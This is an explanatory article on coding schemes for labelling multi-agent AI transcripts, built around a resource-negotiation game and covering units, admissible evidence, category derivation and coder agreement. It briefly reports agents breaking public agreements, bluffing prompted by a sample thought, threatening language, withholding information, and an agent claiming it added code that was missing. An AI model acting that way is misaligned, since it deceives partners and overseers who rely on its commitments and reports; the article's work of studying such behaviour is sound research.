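# Coding the behaviour of AI agents in dialogue transcripts: category definitions, exclusion rules and agreement between coders

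## What a coding scheme does, with a negotiation game as the running example

A coding scheme, or codebook, is a written set of categories and rules for labelling passages of text or recorded talk. Social scientists have long used such schemes to count features of conversation, such as how often the members of a committee disagree. Researchers now apply them to AI agents, which are language models that can call software tools, spend budgets and send messages to one another. "Coding" here means labelling, not programming. Researchers code the transcript, the full record of what the agents wrote and did, to find out how the agents behaved towards one another on the way to a result.

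### Why success rates are not enough

Most tests of AI agents report whether the agent completed its task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass or fail result leaves out the agent's actions and reasoning. Agents with the same score can pose very different risks. An agent that fixes a software bug may have understood the fault or copied the repair from the project's version history. Two agents may both fail, one through a small syntax error and the other by deleting a whole branch of the code.

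A further problem with several agents is that the group can succeed without cooperating. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of 3 to 20 agents shared tasks in an online role-playing game, and they point out that a team can pass while one member does everything and the rest idle. They therefore also measured the share of all actions that helped to bring about the outcome, tracing causes backwards from the final step. The best model completed 52.0% of the tasks and averaged 0.320 on this measure. Since every failed task counts as zero, the average over the completed tasks must be about 0.62, so more than a third of the actions in a typical success contributed nothing. The measure doesn't show whether the agents quarrelled, misunderstood each other or divided the job sensibly.

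Outcome scores can also favour the wrong behaviour. *EAIR* (2026), a study of groups of agents in business settings, includes a scenario with several experimental arms, one of which has a powerful reporter. The agents in that arm finished fastest, in 35.9 minutes on average against 43.1 to 44.3 in the others, and missed the fewest deadlines, but they also investigated least. Ranking the arms by speed and deadlines would therefore put the least careful one first.

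### The basic vocabulary

Suppose two agents share ten hours a day on a laboratory microscope. Agent A writes that it wants six hours. Agent B answers that it was also counting on a good part of the day. A replies that it would rather not risk a clash and will make do with two hours, which it then books. B books three. Five hours go unused, although the six hours A wanted and B's three would have fit.

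The transcript consists of the messages and the two bookings. To count cases like this, a researcher needs a category (or label), which is a single named behaviour that a coder marks as present or absent. This case could be labelled "withdrawal", meaning that an agent retreats to a lower-value choice because coordinating seems risky. The researcher also has to choose the unit of coding, which is the stretch of transcript that receives the label. Here the label would apply only to A's second message if the unit is the message, or to the whole exchange if that is the unit. A label's prevalence is the share of units that receive it.

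The codebook must then state when the label applies. An inclusion criterion is a condition that must hold before a coder may use the category. Here, the two criteria might be that A ended up with less than a workable plan would have given it, and that it gave way to avoid a clash. An exclusion criterion rules out the category even when a passage seems to fit. For example, if B had offered A two hours today and eight tomorrow, and A had accepted, A would have booked the same two hours today, but as part of a bargain. A sensible codebook would exclude this case.

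A coder is a person or language model that applies these rules. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. When coders who work independently give the same labels, the scheme has high inter-rater reliability. A label is valid if it captures the behaviour it names. Coders can agree on a label that isn't valid. For example, two coders could mark withdrawal every time an agent writes "I would rather not risk a clash". They would agree perfectly, but they would be recording the use of a phrase, whether or not the agent withdrew.

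Reliability and validity often conflict. The encyclopedia entry *Observation Systems* gives an early example, the interaction chronograph of the 1940s, which reduced human interaction to lines and blanks on a paper tape. It achieved near-perfect reliability by sacrificing validity. Later systems with more meaningful categories were less reliable. A category like withdrawal is among the harder ones to code reliably, because it depends on why an agent gave way.

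### Older practices behind such schemes

The method comes from two traditions, content analysis and the systematic observation of people in groups. Krippendorff (1980), in *Validity in content analysis*, describes content analysis as replicable and valid inference from communications to their context. It grew out of arguments among journalists about the quality of the mass media. In the second tradition, Bales (1950), in *A Set of Categories for the Analysis of Small Group Interaction*, had an observer use a form to put each act into one of twelve categories as it happened, at 10 to 20 scores a minute. When a member of an imagined meeting sighs and examines his fingernails, the observer scores category 11, whose description includes "withdraws out of field". Bales reported that observers could reach satisfactory reliability, but only after intensive training. Dowie, De Bruijn and De Mattos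 (2022), in *A Coding Scheme for Studying Group Interactions in International Negotiations*, expanded the twelve categories to 24 for business talks between people, partly because critics had found the originals too general. Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks*, kept the twelve and had a language model assign one to each utterance in conversations among simulated teams.

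Many of the newer categories draw on the theory of grounding, the process by which speakers establish that they have understood one another. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, start with a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On their account, Alan had not yet asked his question when he finished the sentence. A contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of understanding it. They stop when both believe they have understood well enough for their purpose. Silence is weak evidence, so people look for positive signs, such as a nod or a fitting reply. They also try to limit their combined effort, so they often say something rough and repair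 it if it fails. Agents can easily skip the acceptance phase. İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Dialogue is the Plan*, imagine one agent telling another to schedule a meeting for 2 PM. The other replies "Confirmed", but the two have different time zones in mind.

### The negotiation game

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) uses a two-agent game to test whether language models can ground a plan and then carry it out. Each round starts with a shared pool of three resources, with names such as wood, stone and gold. The pool has ten units of wood at a price of 1, ten of stone at 1.5 and six of gold at 3. Each agent has a budget of 18 and may buy at most two kinds of resource. Unspent money is worth nothing. Each agent also has three private projects that each turn a fixed bundle of resources into points.

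The agents first exchange messages, up to five each, and nothing they say is binding. Each then submits its purchase without seeing the other's. An overdraw occurs if their combined requests for any resource exceed what the pool holds, in which case the round is void and both earn nothing. After the round, each agent learns what the other bought but not what the other earned, and the next round begins with a fresh pool and a fresh budget.

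One round that Yao and colleagues print in full illustrates the difficulty. Agent A's best project needs five stone and one wood and is worth 9 points. Agent B's best project needs one stone and five wood and is also worth 9. Either agent could run its project twice and earn 18 if it had the pool to itself, but they cannot both do so, because A's two runs would use up all the stone and B's would use up all the wood. Together they can earn at most 19.

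Dividing that joint maximum, M, by the sum of the two separate maxima, C, gives 19/36, or about 0.53. The researchers used this ratio to control how much the agents' interests conflict, and generated scenarios with ratios close to 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. At 1.0, both agents can get their best result at once if they settle on compatible purchases.

The games also varied in whether an agent kept the same partner throughout or faced one whose memory of the game was wiped after each round, and in whether the projects stayed fixed or changed every round. That makes twelve conditions in all. Three models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash) played in all six possible pairings, including each model against itself. Each pairing played ten games per condition, for a total of 720 games of four rounds, or 2,880 rounds. Yao and colleagues tested no flagship models and no pairs of humans.

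They kept only scenarios that all three models could solve alone, at the first attempt, when given all the information, so a pair's poor result is not due to the arithmetic. Pairs overdrew in 15.7% of rounds overall, and in 24.7% where the conflict of interest was sharpest. In those sharpest conflicts, talking raised the pairs' earnings from 18.0% to 63.2% of the best possible joint reward.

### Speech, reasoning and purchase

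Every reply in the game has three fields: "speech", which the partner sees; "thinking", which is hidden from the partner; and "action", which stays empty until the agent buys. Each round therefore leaves three records, which may not match.

In the round with the two 9-point projects, B proposed to take two stone and eight wood and leave A eight stone and two wood. That split would have given them 9 points each, one short of the joint maximum. A accepted and bought exactly its share, but B then bought two stone and ten wood. Together they had asked for twelve wood when only ten were available, so both earned nothing.

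A coder who read only the speech would find a clear proposal and acceptance. The purchases show that B broke the agreement, and its private reasoning gives some idea of how. B worked out its best purchase from scratch, noticed that ten wood would buy two runs and earn 18 points, and bought them. Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia" and find no reference to the agreement in B's reasoning. That seems slightly too strong, because B does assume that A has taken some stone "as discussed", so it had kept part of the conversation but lost the limit on wood.

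The agents' private reasoning also needs careful handling because some of the scheming in it may echo the prompt. The instructions explaining the "thinking" field gave the agents a sample thought that included the words "I should bluff".

### The eight labels

The unit of coding is the round, and a round may carry several labels or none. Five core labels name ways in which grounding fails or succeeds:

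- **Misaligned mental models:** the agents reason from incompatible beliefs about the rules, the resources or each other's projects, and the mismatch stays unresolved.
- **Agreement abandonment:** an agent publicly commits itself to a course of action and then does something else without warning.
- **Coordination withdrawal**, or withdrawal for short: an agent retreats to a lower-value choice because coordinating seems risky.
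- **Domain specialization**, or partition-setting: the agents agree on separate resources, roles or projects and keep to them.
- **Misalignment recovery**, or repair: the agents notice a misunderstanding and correct it together.

Three auxiliary tags cover things that an agent visibly says, and coders may base them on public speech only:

- **Voluntary project disclosure:** an agent reveals concrete facts about its projects without a direct request for them.
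- **Fairness appeal:** an agent justifies a plan in terms of fairness, balance or equal shares.
- **Threatening language:** an agent presses its partner with a threat or an ultimatum.

These lines summarise much longer rules. B's extra two units of wood, for example, count as agreement abandonment because B had publicly named its own share and never withdrew the proposal.

An LLM judge applied the labels to all 2,880 rounds. Yao and colleagues base their main findings on quantities that a program can compute from the purchases: how often a pair overdrew, how much of the best possible joint reward it earned, and how often it reached the maximum. They use the labels only to explain these results, so an error by the judge could make the explanation of why a round went wrong incorrect, but it could not change the overdraw rate. The explanations are also correlational. Misaligned mental models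 and agreement abandonment appear more often in overdrawn rounds than in others, and the researchers treat that as a hint about where to intervene, without claiming that either behaviour caused the overdraw.

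## Choosing the unit to be coded and the evidence a coder may use

Before defining any categories, a researcher has to decide which stretches of transcript to label and what a coder may look at when labelling them. Both choices limit which behaviours a coder can find.

### Messages, rounds and whole runs

Repair is a good test of the unit. In one negotiation that Yao and colleagues print, agent B offered to take three gold and three stone, and suggested that A run one of its projects with two gold and three wood. A replied that there might be confusion, because that project needed one gold and six wood. It then proposed taking three gold and nine wood for itself. B accepted, and both bought what they had agreed.

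*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) follows the conversation analyst Emanuel Schegloff and colleagues in dividing a repair into a source of trouble, a signal that something is wrong, and a solution. Here, B's figures were the source of trouble, and A's reply supplied both the signal and the solution. Yao and colleagues also require uptake, in which the partner visibly adopts the correction, as B did. A coder who labels single messages would see a proposal, a correction and an acceptance, none of which is a repair on its own. Even the signal may be unrecognisable in isolation. In an example from *Mm, Wat?* (2025), one speaker mentions a disc, the other says "horizontally", and the first confirms it. Only the neighbouring turns show that "horizontally" was a check on which disc the speaker meant.

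With the whole game as the unit, the coder can see the repair, but the label no longer records when it happened or how often. The judge in the negotiation study marked repair in 685 of 2,880 rounds. Had it given each of the 720 games a single yes or no, the same repairs could have produced anything from 172 "yes" labels (24% of games), if repairs came four to a game, to 685 (95%), if no game had more than one. A pair that cleared up a misunderstanding in round 1 would get the same "yes" as a pair that overdrew three times before doing so.

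The round works well in this game because it contains a complete negotiation and ends in a purchase. Shorter units suit behaviours that fit into one utterance, such as assigning a task to a named agent, which *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) flags message by message. Other transcripts have no natural rounds, so coders have to find the units as well as label them. In *Canonical Procedural Actions*, Li, Li and Cheng (2026) studied retail customer-service agents and used the action as the unit. An action may take up part of a message or several tool calls, so two coders can disagree about how many actions there are as well as how to label them.

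A coder may need to read more than the stretch being labelled. The judge in the negotiation game reads all four rounds but labels each round only for what happens in it, so it can recognise when a failure in round 2 is repaired in round 3. In *AECP* (2026), a study of teams of coding agents, a language model labels single turns after reading the full run. It needs the full run because a turn counts as repeated exploration only if another agent had already found the same information.

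Narrower reading also has advantages. In *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer*, Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues (2026) have a model process each document or segment separately, and they keep the prompt and answer for each one. A researcher can then trace every label to the text behind it, and the model is less likely to overlook the middle of a long input. But patterns running across segments, such as a repair that spans two rounds, are easy to miss.

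### How the unit affects the numbers

Coding messages instead of rounds would increase the number of units in the negotiation study from 2,880 to as many as 28,800. The increase can be larger when agents use tools. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs by coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps in total, or about 35 per run. The researchers considered purely manual annotation too expensive at that scale, so a model drafted the labels and people reviewed them.

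Smaller units give more data points but not proportionately more evidence. If a pair agrees in round 1 that one agent will take the wood and the other the stone, and keeps to this for all four rounds, coding by round records four rounds of partition-setting from one decision. The human check on the judge has the same weakness, because its 40 rounds came from only 10 games, so they amount to fewer than 40 independent tests.

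In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) coded 7,167 pieces of text from 89 episodes of ALEM, a survival game for teams of three agents. To estimate the uncertainty in their percentages, they repeatedly drew whole episodes at random and recalculated, which kept all the pieces from one episode (roughly 60 to 130) together. On the hardest setting, the share of messages that referred to a joint target was 6.4 percentage points higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemma 4. The 95% interval ran from −3.0 to 16.5, so there may be no difference. Treating every message as independent would probably have made the interval too narrow.

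Even whole runs may not be independent. Li and colleagues tested their codebook on 32 runs that the coders had not seen, but these runs covered only 26 tasks, 16 of which had already appeared in other runs during development. They therefore resampled by task.

Larger units tend to make agreement easier, partly because the coder has less to decide. Lu and colleagues had a model code 23 interviews with researchers and data curators twice, recording whether each of three topics appeared and how many times. The two passes agreed on every yes-or-no judgement, but they gave the same number of mentions in only 83% to 87% of transcripts. The model's counts differed more from those in the original study's published codebook. Both had 15 transcripts discussing consent procedures, so the yes-or-no labels alone would not have revealed the difference. The model counted 40 or 41 mentions and the codebook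 28, although the codebook covered more interviews.

### One label or several

*AECP* gives every turn exactly one primary activity: exploring, implementing, testing or other. This lets it report the share of turns and tokens spent on each activity, with shares that add up to 100%. *From Diagnosis to Redesign* (2026) examines which kinds of argument occur together in debates between agents, so its coders instead marked every code as present or absent in every turn.

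Allowing only one label per message works badly for ordinary messages. For example, an agent that tells a customer a product is available in blue and asks whether to change the order has both presented an option and requested a decision. Li and colleagues keep both labels, and in their two coding runs, about a fifth of the 354 labelled messages and tool calls had more than one action label.

Labels overlap even more often when the unit is a round, because a round contains more than a message does. In the negotiation study, the judge used the five core labels 3,475 times over 2,880 rounds, or 1.2 per round on average. The prevalence figures therefore add up to about 121%, so readers can't treat them as shares of a total. Multiple labels also make agreement harder to calculate, because two coders may agree on some of a round's labels and disagree on others.

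*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used both rules. The study gave pairs of coding agents different features to add to separate copies of the same software, then merged the results. For communication errors, an LLM judge could report at most one category per conversation and had to support it with at least two exact quotes. A conversation with both an ignored question and endless repetition would count towards only one category, so the reported frequencies are best read as minimums. For the symptoms of failed runs, the judge gave one primary symptom and any secondary ones. That seems the better compromise, because it records symptoms that occur together while still allowing a simple ranking.

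### Labelling the pair or a named agent

Yao and colleagues attach their core labels to the round, and only the auxiliary tags identify agent A, agent B or both. This is reasonable for partition-setting and repair, which each require two agents, but usually only one agent withdraws or abandons an agreement. In half of the 720 games the partners were different models, and a reader can't tell from the label which one withdrew. To find out whether GPT-5 mini withdraws more often than Claude, a researcher would have to rely on games in which a model played itself, or recode the mixed games.

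Naming the agent adds another judgement on which coders can differ. The study measured agreement between human labels and the judge with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. For fairness appeals, kappa was 0.66 for the round, 0.55 for agent A and 0.63 for agent B. For project disclosure, it was 0.45 for the round, 0.21 for A and 0.66 for B. With only 40 rounds, the gap between A and B could easily be due to chance, so we can't tell from these figures how much naming the agent lowers agreement.

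Identifying which agent caused a failure is harder still. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, had experts name the responsible agent (or component) and the decisive step in 220 failed runs. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. One reason for the difference is that an agent acts many times in a run, so a coder who picks the wrong step may still name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

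Where a coder places the blame also depends on what the coder thinks should have happened. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, the checker is at fault under Chen and colleagues' rules, because the run was still recoverable until then. Another researcher might reasonably blame the first agent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts differed over which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. In its example, one analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another accepted starting with code. *DoVer* (2025) cites an older benchmark whose annotators were uncertain about 15% to 30% of cases and initially disagreed on about 20%. A label such as withdrawal avoids some of this trouble, since a coder can mark it without deciding whether it ruined the round.

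### Which evidence counts

A coder of the negotiation game could use public messages, private reasoning, purchases, earlier rounds and the result, but only public speech counts for the auxiliary tags. If an agent privately thinks an equal split would be fair and then proposes it without mentioning fairness, the coder does not tag a fairness appeal.

A coder may use private reasoning to support a label of agreement abandonment, but the commitment itself must be public. In one printed round, A told B that it was "leaning toward fiber combinations", then bought nine silicon and no fibre, and the pair overdrew. A's private reasoning included the complaint "They lied to me!" about the previous round, which suggests that A was reacting to a perceived betrayal. The label, however, rests on the public statement and the purchase. If A had only thought about buying fibre, the label would not apply,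 because B would have had no commitment to rely on.

Private reasoning is also uneven evidence. Yao and colleagues list the conversation, purchases, outcome and efficiency as the judge's inputs, but not private reasoning. Yet their rules refer to it and two of their printed examples quote it, so a reader can't tell how far it influenced the labels. In ALEM, Gemini's "reasoning" is a summary supplied by its developer, while Gemma's is the full text.

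Tessera and colleagues coded messages, private notes and reasoning separately with the same nine codes, and the results differed greatly by channel. Gemini predicted or inferred a teammate's intentions in 67.1% of its reasoning traces but only 5.9% of its messages, whereas it assigned actions to teammates in 41.1% of messages and 4.6% of notes. A single figure for how often an agent "models its teammates" would therefore depend mostly on which text the coder had read. Their coder judged each piece on its own text, which keeps the channels separate, but the labels can't show whether a plan in the reasoning is the same as a plan in the message at the same step.

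Evidence from earlier rounds can mislead because the coder may remember more than the agents do. Under the negotiation rules, coders do not tag a disclosure when an agent repeats project details it has already disclosed in the same game, unless the projects have changed. But in half the conditions, one agent's memory was wiped after every round. The rule would still bar the tag when details were repeated to that agent, even though they were new to it. Knowing the result of the round can also bias a coder, who may read the messages more harshly if the negotiation failed.

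Too little context also causes errors. For example, a coder can't tell whether an agent ignored a message without knowing whether the agent received it. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the 184 failures in an older benchmark, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from the agents' outputs alone. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from their own records, an automated method's accuracy fell from 66% to 54% in identifying the responsible agent and from 30% to 17% in identifying the responsible step.

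CooperBench has the clearest rule for combining different kinds of evidence. Khatua and colleagues base each label on the conversation, the code each agent changed, and the outcome (the merge report and test results). They label a failure as a coordination failure only if there is explicit evidence in the conversation. If the only evidence is in the code or an error message, the coder defaults to an implementation failure, meaning that one agent wrote incomplete or faulty code.

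In one case described by Khatua and colleagues, an agent promised to add two parameters to a function and later reported that it had done so. After the merge, one parameter was missing and the tests failed. The error message alone would suggest an ordinary bug, but the conversation shows that the agent broke a commitment. Requiring evidence from the conversation keeps coders from treating every crash as a social breakdown, but it probably undercounts failures in which both agents silently made incompatible assumptions. Khatua and colleagues don't apply this rule entirely strictly. One of their examples of a coordination failure is a pair of agents that exchanged no messages, with the empty conversation listed as the evidence. That may be a sensible reading, but a codebook should state whether silence counts as evidence.

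To check the judge, human experts independently labelled 50 randomly chosen runs with the same rubric. Their labels matched the judge's on 48 runs, or 96%, with a 95% interval of 86% to 99%. This rate isn't corrected for chance agreement, and Khatua and colleagues don't specify whether the secondary symptoms had to match too. Because the experts and the judge used the same rubric, their agreement is evidence that the default rule was applied consistently, but not that it sorts failures correctly.

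Requiring coders to cite their evidence makes such labels easier to inspect and can reveal disagreement that the labels alone don't show. Li and colleagues had the same model label the 32 test runs twice, in isolation, and the two sets of labelled actions overlapped by 0.982 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a match also required citing the same surrounding events, the overlap fell to 0.798. Nearly a fifth of the matching labels therefore rested on different citations. These differences aren't necessarily errors, because different events can support a label equally well, but someone would have to read the transcripts to judge whether the citations were adequate.

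## Finding the categories

Once the unit and the admissible evidence are settled, the researcher must decide which behaviours to name. Coders can count only behaviours that the codebook labels. Categories usually come from people who read transcripts until they notice patterns, from a language model that proposes category names which people then merge, or from existing concepts in research on human interaction.

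### Reading upwards from transcripts

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy of failures that several later studies reuse. The researchers had no agreed list of failures to start from, so they used grounded theory, which derives categories from the data instead of testing a hypothesis. They took runs from five systems with different structures, working on programming and mathematics tasks. Six experts went through about 150 runs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and named the failures they noticed. They compared new cases with earlier ones, kept notes and grouped the names into a draft list. They stopped at "saturation", when further runs produced no new kinds of failure.

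Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this. Reading all 150 runs in 20 hours would allow eight minutes per run, so the experts presumably divided the runs or skimmed them. Saturation suggests that more runs from the same five systems would add few new categories, but another kind of system might still fail in new ways.

The draft categories then needed definitions that different people would apply in the same way. In each of three rounds, three annotators independently labelled five runs, discussed every disagreement, and reworded, added, merged or removed categories. They covered 15 runs in total and spent about ten hours on the discussions alone. The final list had 14 failure modes in three groups: system design (such as repeating finished steps), misalignment between agents (such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's input) and verification (such as stopping too early).

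The annotators' kappa of 0.88 is an average for the final rounds, which had five runs each, not for the 150 runs that the abstract mentions in the same sentence. The runs in those rounds came from the collection that had produced the categories. The result is good evidence that three people who had refined the definitions together could apply them consistently, but weaker evidence about how well a newcomer would do.

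Cemri and colleagues also tested the finished categories on two systems and two sets of tasks they had not used to develop the categories, and reported a kappa of 0.79. In the introduction they attribute this figure to the LLM judge, but in the methods section they attribute it to a further round of human annotation. The human round seems the more likely source because the methods section gives more detail. Across all these agreement exercises, the experts labelled only 21 runs.

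Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 as the judge to label the full collection of 1,642 runs. They tested it on a held-out part of the human-labelled runs, where it reached a kappa of 0.58 and an accuracy of 89%. Adding worked examples to its prompt raised these to 0.77 and 94%.

The accuracy figures overstate the judge's performance because most failures are absent from most runs. The better version had a precision of 83% (the share of its "yes" labels that the experts shared) and a recall of 77% (the share of the experts' "yes" labels that it found). Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that the experts marked a failure as present in about 16% of their judgements, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right about 84% of the time. The improvement from adding examples suggests that the written definitions alone did not fully convey what the experts meant.

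### Letting a model propose the names

Yao and colleagues first had an LLM judge look through the negotiation games and propose free-form names for the patterns it found. They then merged names with similar meanings into candidate categories, which human reviewers reduced to the five core labels and three auxiliary tags.

Some of this merging is still visible in the codebook, where repair includes explicit coordination, useful disclosure and mutual accommodation when they help to rebuild a shared understanding. This keeps the list short, but a researcher who wants to study accommodation by itself can't identify it from the labels. Yao and colleagues don't report how many names the model proposed or which ones the reviewers discarded, so it is hard to judge what else the merging removed.

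Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe a more elaborate procedure. They studied debates in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Their corpus consisted of 3,211 debates that had ended in a wrong answer. They built the categories as follows:

1. A small model turned each debate into an "evidence card". The card summarised the failure, listed the errors in each round and gave three to eight short tags, each with supporting evidence.
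2. The researchers set six broad headings in advance: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. They mapped the tags to these headings, left weak fits "unmapped" and merged near-duplicates.
3. For each heading, the model proposed five or six narrower labels from a sample of 50 tags, and the researchers removed redundant ones by hand.
4. An algorithm clustered the unmapped tags by similarity of meaning. A second model then reviewed whether each cluster fitted an existing label, needed a new one or should stay unmapped.
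5. Any label with more than 600 distinct tags went through clustering again, to be split into narrower labels.

They repeated the process until no label exceeded the limit. The final set has six broad categories, 24 labels below them and 11 more at the most detailed level.

The unmapped pile is the most useful part of this design because it can show researchers that a heading is missing. Without it, the model would have to put every tag under one of the six headings, however poor the fit. But if the small model leaves a behaviour out of the evidence card, that behaviour has no tag to cluster in the later steps. The six headings also came from the researchers, so the categories come only partly from the transcripts.

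Another model might have proposed quite different categories. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, had eight models each write a codebook for each of six workplace topics, using the same instructions and the same 15 interviews per topic. GPT-4.1 wrote 15 detailed codes per topic on average, while DeepSeek v4-pro wrote 25. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 separated overall sustainability, working hours, the causes of workload, protected time, and stress. GPT-4.1 had three codes for the same area, none of them specifically about stress or working hours, so someone using its codebook couldn't directly count how often employees mentioned stress.

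Tamme and colleagues then had the models apply the codebooks to 13,166 passages from 668 interviews. Codebooks with more codes did not always cover more passages. DeepSeek's 25 codes covered 66% of them, while Claude Sonnet 5's 22 covered 75%. When a model coded the same material three times with its own codebook, its agreement with itself averaged between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the model. When all eight models applied one shared codebook, agreement between them was about 0.69. A model's consistency with itself is therefore a poor guide to whether another model would apply the categories in the same way.

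The study has no human reference, so it can't show which codebook is best. Each model also wrote only one codebook per topic, so some of the differences between models might also have appeared between two attempts by the same model. But asking two or three models for candidate categories takes little effort, and a distinction that appears in only one model's list is worth checking against the transcripts.

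### Borrowing a concept from research on people

Repair is the easier of the running example's concepts to borrow, because researchers have studied it for half a century. Healey, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiating shared understanding*, explain that conversation analysts classify a repair by who signals the problem, who fixes it and where in the sequence of turns this happens. The problem may be in speaking, hearing or understanding. In one of their recordings, two students are designing a flat. One says "preferably square-shaped", the other signals a problem by asking whether this refers to the mirror, and the first fixes it by answering that it refers to the room.

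Healey and colleagues describe a protocol for coding repair in which the coder answers a series of yes/no questions about each turn, starting with whether it edits, amends or reprises part of an utterance. They took about twelve hours to choose and analyse four examples by discussion. Coding the same four with the protocol takes less than an hour, including instruction, but only about 75% of its classifications match an expert's. Healey and colleagues know of no protocol that covers every kind of repair. Some cover only speakers correcting themselves, and others only requests for clarification.

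A researcher who borrows the term "repair" has to specify which parts of the concept it covers. In conversation analysis, a speaker who says "a hundred and ten, no, a hundred and thirty" has made a repair. The negotiation scheme is narrower here, because it counts an agent's correction of its own figure only if the partner visibly takes it up. It is wider in another respect, because it also covers responses to a potential conflict or an earlier failed round. Two agents that understood each other perfectly, overdrew anyway and then agreed on a new plan could receive the label. The rate at which the judge marked repair is therefore not comparable with rates of repair in human conversation.

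The meanings of "withdrawal" are much further apart. In *Simulating Couple Conflict*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a pair of simulated clients for training couples therapists. They drew on research into a pattern in which one partner criticises and demands change while the other withdraws, by avoiding or ending the discussion or by becoming defensive. Two of the researchers coded seven transcripts of real sessions for this pattern and for six stages of a therapy session. They agreed closely (kappa 0.88) and found the pattern in five transcripts.

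In Yao and colleagues' example of withdrawal, Agent A proposes taking six stone and leaving four. B asks for six instead, explaining that this would let it run a project twice and earn 18 points. A suggests five each, and B agrees. The judge labelled this withdrawal because the agents settled for a safe split without fully comparing the more valuable plans. A coder trained on couples would find no withdrawal, because both agents stay in the discussion, make proposals and explain what they want.

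Conversely, an agent might answer every question about its plans with "I'd rather not discuss that" and then buy the most valuable bundle it can afford. It has withdrawn in the couples sense but not in the game's sense, because it never retreated to a lower-value purchase.

Two coders told only to "mark withdrawal" could mark either behaviour, or a mixture, and close agreement between them would not show which they had marked. Yao and colleagues' fuller name, "coordination withdrawal", helps a little, but coders have to rely mainly on the definition to tell the two behaviours apart.

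A label can lose its definition even when it comes from another codebook for agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matches three of its own cases to MAST. In one case, agents looking for consensus anchored on a midpoint. This did not fit any single MAST entry, so the study uses the closest, failure mode 2.4, which it describes as agents converging on different interpretations of the same target. But MAST defines 2.4 as information withholding. A later review that added up the "2.4" cases from both studies would combine two unrelated behaviours.

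### Testing a finished set

Wherever the categories came from, the researcher should check them before the main coding begins. One check is coverage, or how much of the relevant behaviour fits the categories. Asking people to use the list is a poor way to measure coverage, because the list directs their attention. Pitre and colleagues avoided this problem by asking human annotators, three per debate, to describe in their own words what had gone wrong in 200 failed debates before they saw the taxonomy. The researchers then matched the descriptions to the labels. Of the errors described, 93.4% fitted a detailed label and 98.1% fitted at least a broad category.

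This is a strong result, and other studies could easily copy the test, but it depends on how generously the researchers matched descriptions to labels. The 200 debates were also the same kind of failures that the categories came from, so the test can't show how well the labels would cover other material. Vague labels also make high coverage easy to achieve, since a single category called "something went wrong" would score 100%.

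The categories should be separable, so that a coder can tell from the evidence which one applies. Cemri and colleagues examined how often their categories occur together. Correlations between the three broad groups were low, at 0.17 to 0.32, but those between some individual failure modes reached 0.63. They warn that an automated judge may confuse failures with similar symptoms. For example, when an agent lacks a fact it needs, another agent may have withheld the fact, or the first agent may have ignored the message containing it or lost part of the conversation history.

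Correlation is only an indirect test of whether coders can distinguish two behaviours. Behaviours that are easy to tell apart can still occur together, as when an agent repeats a step because it has lost the conversation history. Two labels may also seldom occur together simply because coders pick one or the other more or less at random. Listing the cases in which one coder chose label X and another chose label Y is more informative. In the negotiation game, withdrawal and partition-setting are an obvious pair to check. If A buys only glass and B buys only rubies, the purchases look the same whether the two agreed on a division or A gave up its best project to avoid a clash.

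Researchers also have to choose how specific the categories should be. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of agents solving puzzles together, groups failures into clusters with names such as "failed_to_confirm_wall_layout", which came up most often in a maze task. Such a label is useful to a developer who wants to improve performance in mazes, but it doesn't apply to a task about seating plans. A broader label, such as "acted without confirming shared information", would apply to both.

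Labels can also be too broad. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied MAST's original prompt and definitions to conversations between small models. The judge model labelled 88.2% of the conversations as having system-design failures before training and 88.3% afterwards. A category that fits almost nine in ten conversations does little to distinguish them. The judge may also have applied the label too often, since the study used GPT-5 mini instead of o1, the model for which the kappa of 0.77 was published.

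Coders agree less on detailed categories than on broad ones. When Pitre and colleagues' annotators could see the taxonomy, their overlap (the labels they shared as a fraction of all the labels they used) was 0.82 for the broad categories and 0.73 for the detailed ones. Very detailed schemes also produce labels that are rarely used. Information withholding, one of MAST's 14 failure modes, has a published share of 0.85%, which leaves few cases from which to draw conclusions. The published percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found, not of runs.

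Pitre and colleagues' limit of 600 tags keeps any one label from dominating, but a category may be large just because agents do one thing very often, not because it contains several behaviours. It seems better to split a label when its parts would lead to different conclusions. For example, withdrawing after an overdraw might need a different remedy from withdrawing before any conflict.

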